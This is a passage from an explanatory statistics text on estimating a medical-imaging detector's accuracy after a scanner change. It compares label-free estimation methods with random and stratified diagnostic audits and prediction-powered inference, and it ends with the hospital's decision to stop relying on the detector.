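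More unlabelled scans reduce random error but don't correct the bias from a false assumption. In the earlier example, where three detectors err independently, the standard error was 1.1 points with 5,000 scans and would be 0.11 points with 500,000. But if two of the detectors share mistakes, the method can estimate 91% accuracy for a model that is right 80% of the time, and more scans only narrow the range around 91%.

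The critic-based bound of Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) keeps the two parts separate. With n_S source scans and n_T new ones, its allowance for sampling noise is

√( (n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T) ),

where δ is the accepted chance that noise breaks the bound. For 1,000 source scans, 5,000 new ones and δ = 5%, the allowance is 7.9 points. It would raise the 28% error limit in the earlier example to about 36%. With unlimited new scans it would still be 7.7 points, because there are only 1,000 source scans.

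The rest of the bound assumes that the critic reaches the true discrepancy, and δ does not include the probability that this assumption fails. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that the bound depends on how well the critic's training objective works as a surrogate for the discrepancy it is meant to maximise.

### Rehearsing the method on labelled shifts

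The best evidence about the second kind of error comes from testing the method on labelled datasets that differ from the hospital's source data. The hospital hides the labels of each dataset in turn, runs the whole procedure on it and compares the estimate with the true accuracy. If the method includes a line fitted to several shifts, the hospital has to refit that line each time without the dataset under test.

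Suppose the hospital and a partner have six such datasets:

| Labelled dataset | Estimate | True accuracy | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older scanner of another make | 88% | 87% | +1 |
| Outpatient clinic | 89% | 86% | +3 |
| Scans from five years ago | 85% | 87% | −2 |
| Partner hospital, main scanner | 86% | 79% | +7 |
| Partner hospital, portable scanner | 80% | 71% | +9 |
| Patients over 80 | 84% | 84% | 0 |

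The MAE is 3.7 points, which sounds good. But the errors average +3 and have a standard deviation of 4.2, and six values are few. The usual 95% range for one further error is

3 ± 2.57 × 4.2 × √(1 + 1/6) = 3 ± 11.8 points,

where 2.57 is the multiplier for six values from a normal distribution. Subtracting this from 83% gives a corrected estimate of 80%, with a range of 68% to 92%. So an average error under four points is compatible with a range 24 points wide.

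A cruder calculation does not rely on the normal distribution. If the new scanner's error is equally likely to have any rank among all seven errors, the probability that it falls between the smallest and largest of the other six is 5/7, or 71%. Reaching 95% this way would take 39 labelled datasets.

Both calculations assume that the new scanner's shift is of the same sort as those in the rehearsal. Garg and colleagues point out that finding labelled shifts that behave like the new one requires knowing a good deal beforehand about what has changed. The estimates in the table are also much too high for the two datasets on which the detector did worst. Rosenfeld and Garg found the same pattern across many image benchmarks, where the three earlier methods they examined usually overestimated accuracy, and by more as true accuracy fell. A rehearsal on mild shifts will therefore make a method look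 more reliable than it is, and the range for a severe shift should extend further below the estimate than above it.

The accuracies measured from labels in a rehearsal also contain sampling noise. With only 100 labels, a dataset's measured accuracy could be eight points off, and the hospital would mistake this noise for an error in the method.

### When methods conflict and when they agree

A second check is to compare estimates from methods that make different assumptions. If two estimates differ, at least one must be off by at least half the difference. The second detector's counts imply an accuracy of 90% under label shift and at most 80% if half the patients are ill, so at least one of these estimates is off by five points or more. The hospital can learn this without diagnosing any patients, but it can't tell from this check which estimate to discard.

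Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence. All of them use the same scans and returned labels, so they can all be wrong in World B. They may also err in the same direction, as the three methods in Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison did. Language models that grade other models' answers can have the same problem. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that pooling repeated verdicts added little when the errors were correlated.

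Methods should therefore differ in what would make them fail. Agreement-on-the-line and plain agreement together provide little more evidence than either alone if they use the same reference models. A prevalence figure from a disease registry is more useful because it adds information that the scans don't contain.

### What a method is worth in labels

If doctors diagnose a random sample of the new scans, the detector's accuracy can be estimated without any assumption about the shift. For n scans and a true accuracy of p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy this is 0.4/√n, so 100 labels give a standard error of four percentage points and a 95% range of about ±8 points (1.96 × 4). Halving the range takes four times as many labels, so 400 labels give about ±4 points.

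This makes it possible to price a label-free method by asking how many random labels would give the same average error:

1. If errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, their average size is s × √(2/π), or about 0.8s.
2. For n random labels, s = √(p(1 − p)/n).
3. Setting the average size equal to the method's MAE, M, and solving for n gives n = (2/π) × p(1 − p)/M².

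At 80% accuracy, n = 0.102/M². A method with an MAE of 5 points is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from 0.102/0.05² ≈ 40 labels, and one with an MAE of 1.3 points is about as accurate as an estimate from 0.102/0.013² ≈ 600. The table applies the formula to the errors reported earlier for methods that need only top-1 predictions. It assumes 80% accuracy throughout, although the true accuracies varied.

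| Method and data | MAE (points) | Equivalent random labels |
|---|---|---|
| ALine-D, satellite photographs | 1.30 | 600 |
| ALine-D, wildlife photographs | 4.95 | 42 |
| ALine-D, tissue slides from other hospitals | 5.47 | 34 |
| CLIP's labels treated as correct, 18 datasets | 10.32 | 10 |
| Plain agreement, 18 datasets | 14.87 | 5 |

The method's estimate is as accurate as one from 600 labels on one dataset and 34 on another, and a hospital with a new scanner doesn't know in advance which dataset its own will resemble. On the medical data, measuring accuracy on 50 diagnosed cases would on average have been more accurate than using the method.

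The comparison still makes the methods look better than they are, because the formula gives the likely size of a random sample's error, while a method's error on a new shift can only be guessed from past tests. A method with an average error of five points can also occasionally be off by 20, which would very rarely happen with a random sample of 40 labels.

If the hospital trusts its rehearsals, it can combine the method's estimate with the estimate from real labels, weighting each by one over its variance. If the method is as precise as 40 labels, combining it with 100 real labels gives an estimate as precise as 140 labels would. But if the method's error on the new scanner is unlike its errors in the rehearsals, the combined estimate can be worse than the one from the 100 labels alone.

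### Testing the claim of 90%

Often the hospital only has to decide whether the old figure of 90% still holds. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the figure when it is true, and wants an 80% chance of rejecting it if accuracy has fallen to 80%. The number of labels it needs is

n = [ (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8) ]² ≈ 69,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard bell curve with 95% and 80% of the area below them. In practice, the hospital would diagnose 70 scans and reject the 90% figure if the detector got 12 or more wrong. A detector that is still 90% accurate would fail this test 4.4% of the time, and one that is 80% accurate would fail it 77% of the time, slightly below the target because the number of errors has to be whole.

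Smaller drops take many more labels to detect. By the same formula, telling 90% accuracy from 85% takes about 250. Only 12 diagnoses are enough to detect a large drop reliably. If the hospital rejected the 90% estimate whenever the model got four or more of the 12 wrong, it would detect World B 93% of the time, with a 2.6% chance of a false alarm. No method that uses only the model's predicted labels can detect World B.

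The hospital must choose the scans to be diagnosed at random, so it can't use only patients whom doctors followed up because the detector flagged them. The diagnoses must also be correct and made without knowledge of the detector's answer. If 5% of them are wrong at random, a detector that is 80% accurate will appear to be 77% accurate (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05), and buying more diagnoses of the same quality won't correct that three-point error.

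### Choosing scans by whether the models agree

The hospital can still use the unlabelled scans to get a more precise estimate from the same number of diagnoses. In stratified sampling, it divides the new scans into groups, or strata, each containing scans that the detector is likely to get right about equally often. It then diagnoses a random sample from each stratum and weights the detector's accuracy on that sample by the stratum's share of all the new scans. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method for classifiers.

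Let W be a stratum's share of the scans and p the detector's accuracy in it. If the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to its size, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ W p(1 − p).

This variance is never larger than that of a simple random sample, apart from small rounding effects. It is smallest when the detector is nearly always right in some strata and nearly always wrong in others. Neyman allocation can reduce the variance further by taking more labels from strata where the answers vary more, in proportion to W√(p(1 − p)). The variance is then (1/n) × (Σ W√(p(1 − p)))².

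A badly chosen division into strata wastes effort by making the estimate less precise, but it does not bias the estimate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this point about audits of online comments, in which a classifier sorts the comments into strata and people judge a sample from each. Even a poor classifier cannot bias the estimate, because people make the final judgement.

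Fogliato and colleagues tested this on a CLIP image classifier, using ten strata. The reduction in labels needed ranged from none on one dataset to about tenfold on another. They formed the strata from confidence scores, either the classifier's own or those of a stronger auxiliary model. The hospital's detector returns only labels, so the hospital can use only the second kind of score, by reading the probability that its own network gives to whatever label the detector returned.

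*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) forms strata from the tested classifier's outputs alone. For a two-class detector that returns only labels, this gives just two strata, flagged and unflagged. Dividing the scans by whether a reference model agrees with the detector is usually more useful. For the haemorrhage detector and its five monitoring networks, stratifying by unanimous agreement would save about 11% of the labels with proportional allocation and 17% with Neyman allocation.

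Neyman allocation requires the hospital to guess the accuracy in each stratum before it has any labels. Fogliato and colleagues found that poor guesses can make the estimate less precise than one from a simple random sample, and they advise caution when the new data may differ from the old. Proportional allocation is therefore safer for a new scanner.

Suppose the hospital has one reference model and buys 100 diagnoses in proportion to the size of four strata:

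| Detector's label | Reference model | New scans | Diagnoses | Detector right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Agrees | 2,500 | 50 | 42 |
| Flagged | Disagrees | 1,000 | 20 | 7 |
| Not flagged | Agrees | 1,250 | 25 | 24 |
| Not flagged | Disagrees | 250 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | 5,000 | 100 | 76 |

The estimated accuracy is 76%, with a 95% range of about ±7 points. A simple random sample of the same size and with the same result would give about ±8. The four strata make the 100 labels as precise as about 136 random ones. Stratifying only by the detector's own labels would have matched about 105 random labels, and stratifying only by agreement with the reference model would have matched about 131, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the reference model.

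### Correcting the reference model's verdicts

If the hospital has already diagnosed a simple random sample, it can use the reference model afterwards. Prediction-powered inference treats the reference model's labels as a cheap proxy for the correct ones and uses the diagnosed scans to remove the resulting bias. For accuracy, the proxy for "the detector is right" is "the reference model agrees". The estimate is

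accuracy in the sample + λ × (agreement on the undiagnosed scans − agreement in the sample).

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the proxy is biased. If the proxy is yes-or-no and there are many more unlabelled scans than labelled ones, the best λ is the detector's accuracy when the models agree minus its accuracy when they disagree.

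Suppose the hospital diagnosed 100 randomly chosen scans, and the reference model agreed with the detector on 70 of them, compared with 75% of the other scans. The detector was right on 62 of these 70 scans and on 12 of the remaining 30, or 74 in total. λ is 89% − 40% = 0.49, so the estimate is 74% + 0.49 × 5 points = 76.4%. The formula raises the estimate because the sample had, by chance, a higher share of disagreements than the other scans.

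Treating the proxy as the truth, without the correction, can produce a range that misses the true value, as happened in every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects for language-model graders' errors differently, by building their true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the rule that the proxy reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between proxy and truth. In the stratified audit, ρ² between agreement and correctness is 0.24, so the proxy would save about 24% of the labels. Stratifying by agreement alone saves the same share. The two techniques use the same information, so the hospital would gain almost nothing by applying both with the same reference model.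 Fogliato and colleagues likewise found almost no difference in precision once they had stratified the sample.

Chen, Guo and Li tested the rule on three medical datasets, estimating averages and proportions rather than a classifier's accuracy. The mathematics is the same:

| Quantity | ρ² of the best proxy | Labels without the proxy | Labels with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in the shares of two types of pancreatic cell | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
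| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | Below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

The cell example saved less than the rule suggests because it had only 500 unlabelled cells. The melanoma model saved almost nothing, although it ranked images fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.83. Only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and it is hard to track anything so rare with a proxy. The same problem arises with a detector that is wrong on 2% of scans, because its errors are also rare. In simulations, gains also levelled off once there were 10 to 20 unlabelled cases for each labelled one. The hospital already has about 50 unlabelled scans for each labelled one, so collecting more unlabelled scans would hardly help.

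*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much yes-or-no proxies can help. If the proxy matches the truth no more often than the tested model is right, ρ² is at most one half. No unbiased method that uses a random sample of labels can then more than double the sample's effective size, however many unlabelled inputs there are. For a two-class task, the condition means that the reference model is no more accurate than the detector. In the hospital's audit the reference model was more accurate, at 81% against 76%, but the saving was still only 24%. On multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues also found that the gain stayed below a factor of two unless the strongest models judged a much weaker one.

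A high rate of agreement does not guarantee a saving in labels. Suppose a detector is right on 90% of scans, and a reference model agrees with it on 90% of scans whether the detector is right or wrong. The proxy then matches the truth on 82% of scans, but ρ is zero, so the hospital needs as many labels as it would without the proxy.

Scores from the reference model help here too. When Dorner and colleagues replaced a judge's yes-or-no verdict with the probability the judge gave to the tested model's answer, they consistently saved more labels. The tested model still had to return only its answer.

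### Evaluating several models together

A hospital with several detectors can use a few diagnoses to evaluate all of them. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation (SSME), which fits labelled and unlabelled inputs together to estimate how the models' scores are distributed within each true class. It uses these distributions to calculate the probability of each class for every unlabelled input, and then each model's expected accuracy.

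With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME's accuracy estimates were off by an average of about 1.5 percentage points across five two-class tasks. But SSME needs every model's probabilities for all classes. For models that return only labels, the nearest equivalent tested was Dawid and Skene's method. The table gives average errors in the accuracy estimates, in percentage points.

| Task | 20 labels alone | Dawid and Skene, 20 labels | SSME, 20 labels | 100 labels alone | Dawid and Skene, 100 labels |
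|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Return to the emergency department | 5.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Hospital admission | 7.3 | 19.6 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 17.8 |
| Molecules that inhibit a virus | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Toxic comments | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| News topics | 5.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Sentence pairs | 7.5 | 11.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10.7 |

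The label-only method beat plain counting on four of the seven tasks with 20 labels, but on none with 100. It did worst on hospital admission, where the average correlation between the classifiers was 0.93, as one would expect because the method assumes independent errors. On every task except returns to the emergency department, its error fell only slightly as the number of labels rose, probably because 100 labels have little influence when combined with 1,000 unlabelled examples.

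SSME also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, and Shanmugam and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. The hospital can satisfy this assumption by diagnosing a random sample of the new scans. Its 1,000 source scans are not a suitable substitute, either for SSME or for prediction-powered inference.

The techniques differ in the outputs they need:

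| Technique | From the tested model | From reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Label | Nothing |
| Stratifying by agreement | Label | Label; scores help |
| Prediction-powered inference | Label | Label; scores help |
| Dawid and Skene with some correct labels | Label | Label |
| SSME | All probabilities | All probabilities |

For a label-only detector, the sensible choice is a random sample stratified by agreement.

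### The hospital's report

Before looking at any results, the hospital decides that it will not rely on the second detector unless its accuracy is at least 85%. It then has four pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Accuracy on the new scanner | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, label shift | 90% | 75% of the new patients are ill, and error rates have not changed |
| Counts, unchanged prevalence | At most 80% | Half of the new patients are ill |
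| Agreement-on-the-line, corrected after rehearsal | 80% (68% to 92%) | The new scanner resembles the six shifts in the rehearsal |
| Stratified audit of 100 scans | 76% (69% to 83%) | Random selection and correct diagnoses |

The first two conflict, and the third doesn't show whether the detector meets the 85% requirement. Only the audit is enough to conclude that it doesn't, because even the top of the audit's range is below 85%. The hospital reports 76%, with a range of 69% to 83%. It notes that the agreement-based figure is consistent with this but doesn't average the two, because the range would then depend on the six rehearsals.

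The diagnoses also explain the conflict in the counts, because they show that the extra flags are mostly false alarms. Of the 100 patients in the audit, 52 were ill, which is close to the old 50% and far from the 75% that label shift requires. The detector flagged 49 of the 52 ill patients (94%) but cleared only 27 of the 48 healthy ones (56%), compared with 90% on the old scanner.

The hospital therefore stops acting on the detector's answers unless a radiologist has also read the scan, and asks the vendor whether it can raise the threshold for flagging. The hospital can try new thresholds on the 100 scans it has already diagnosed, without labelling any more. But it can't use those scans to confirm the repair, because the threshold that does best on them will look better than it is. It needs to diagnose new scans and test whether accuracy is now above 80%. If accuracy is back at 90%, this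 takes about 83 new diagnoses, with the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before.
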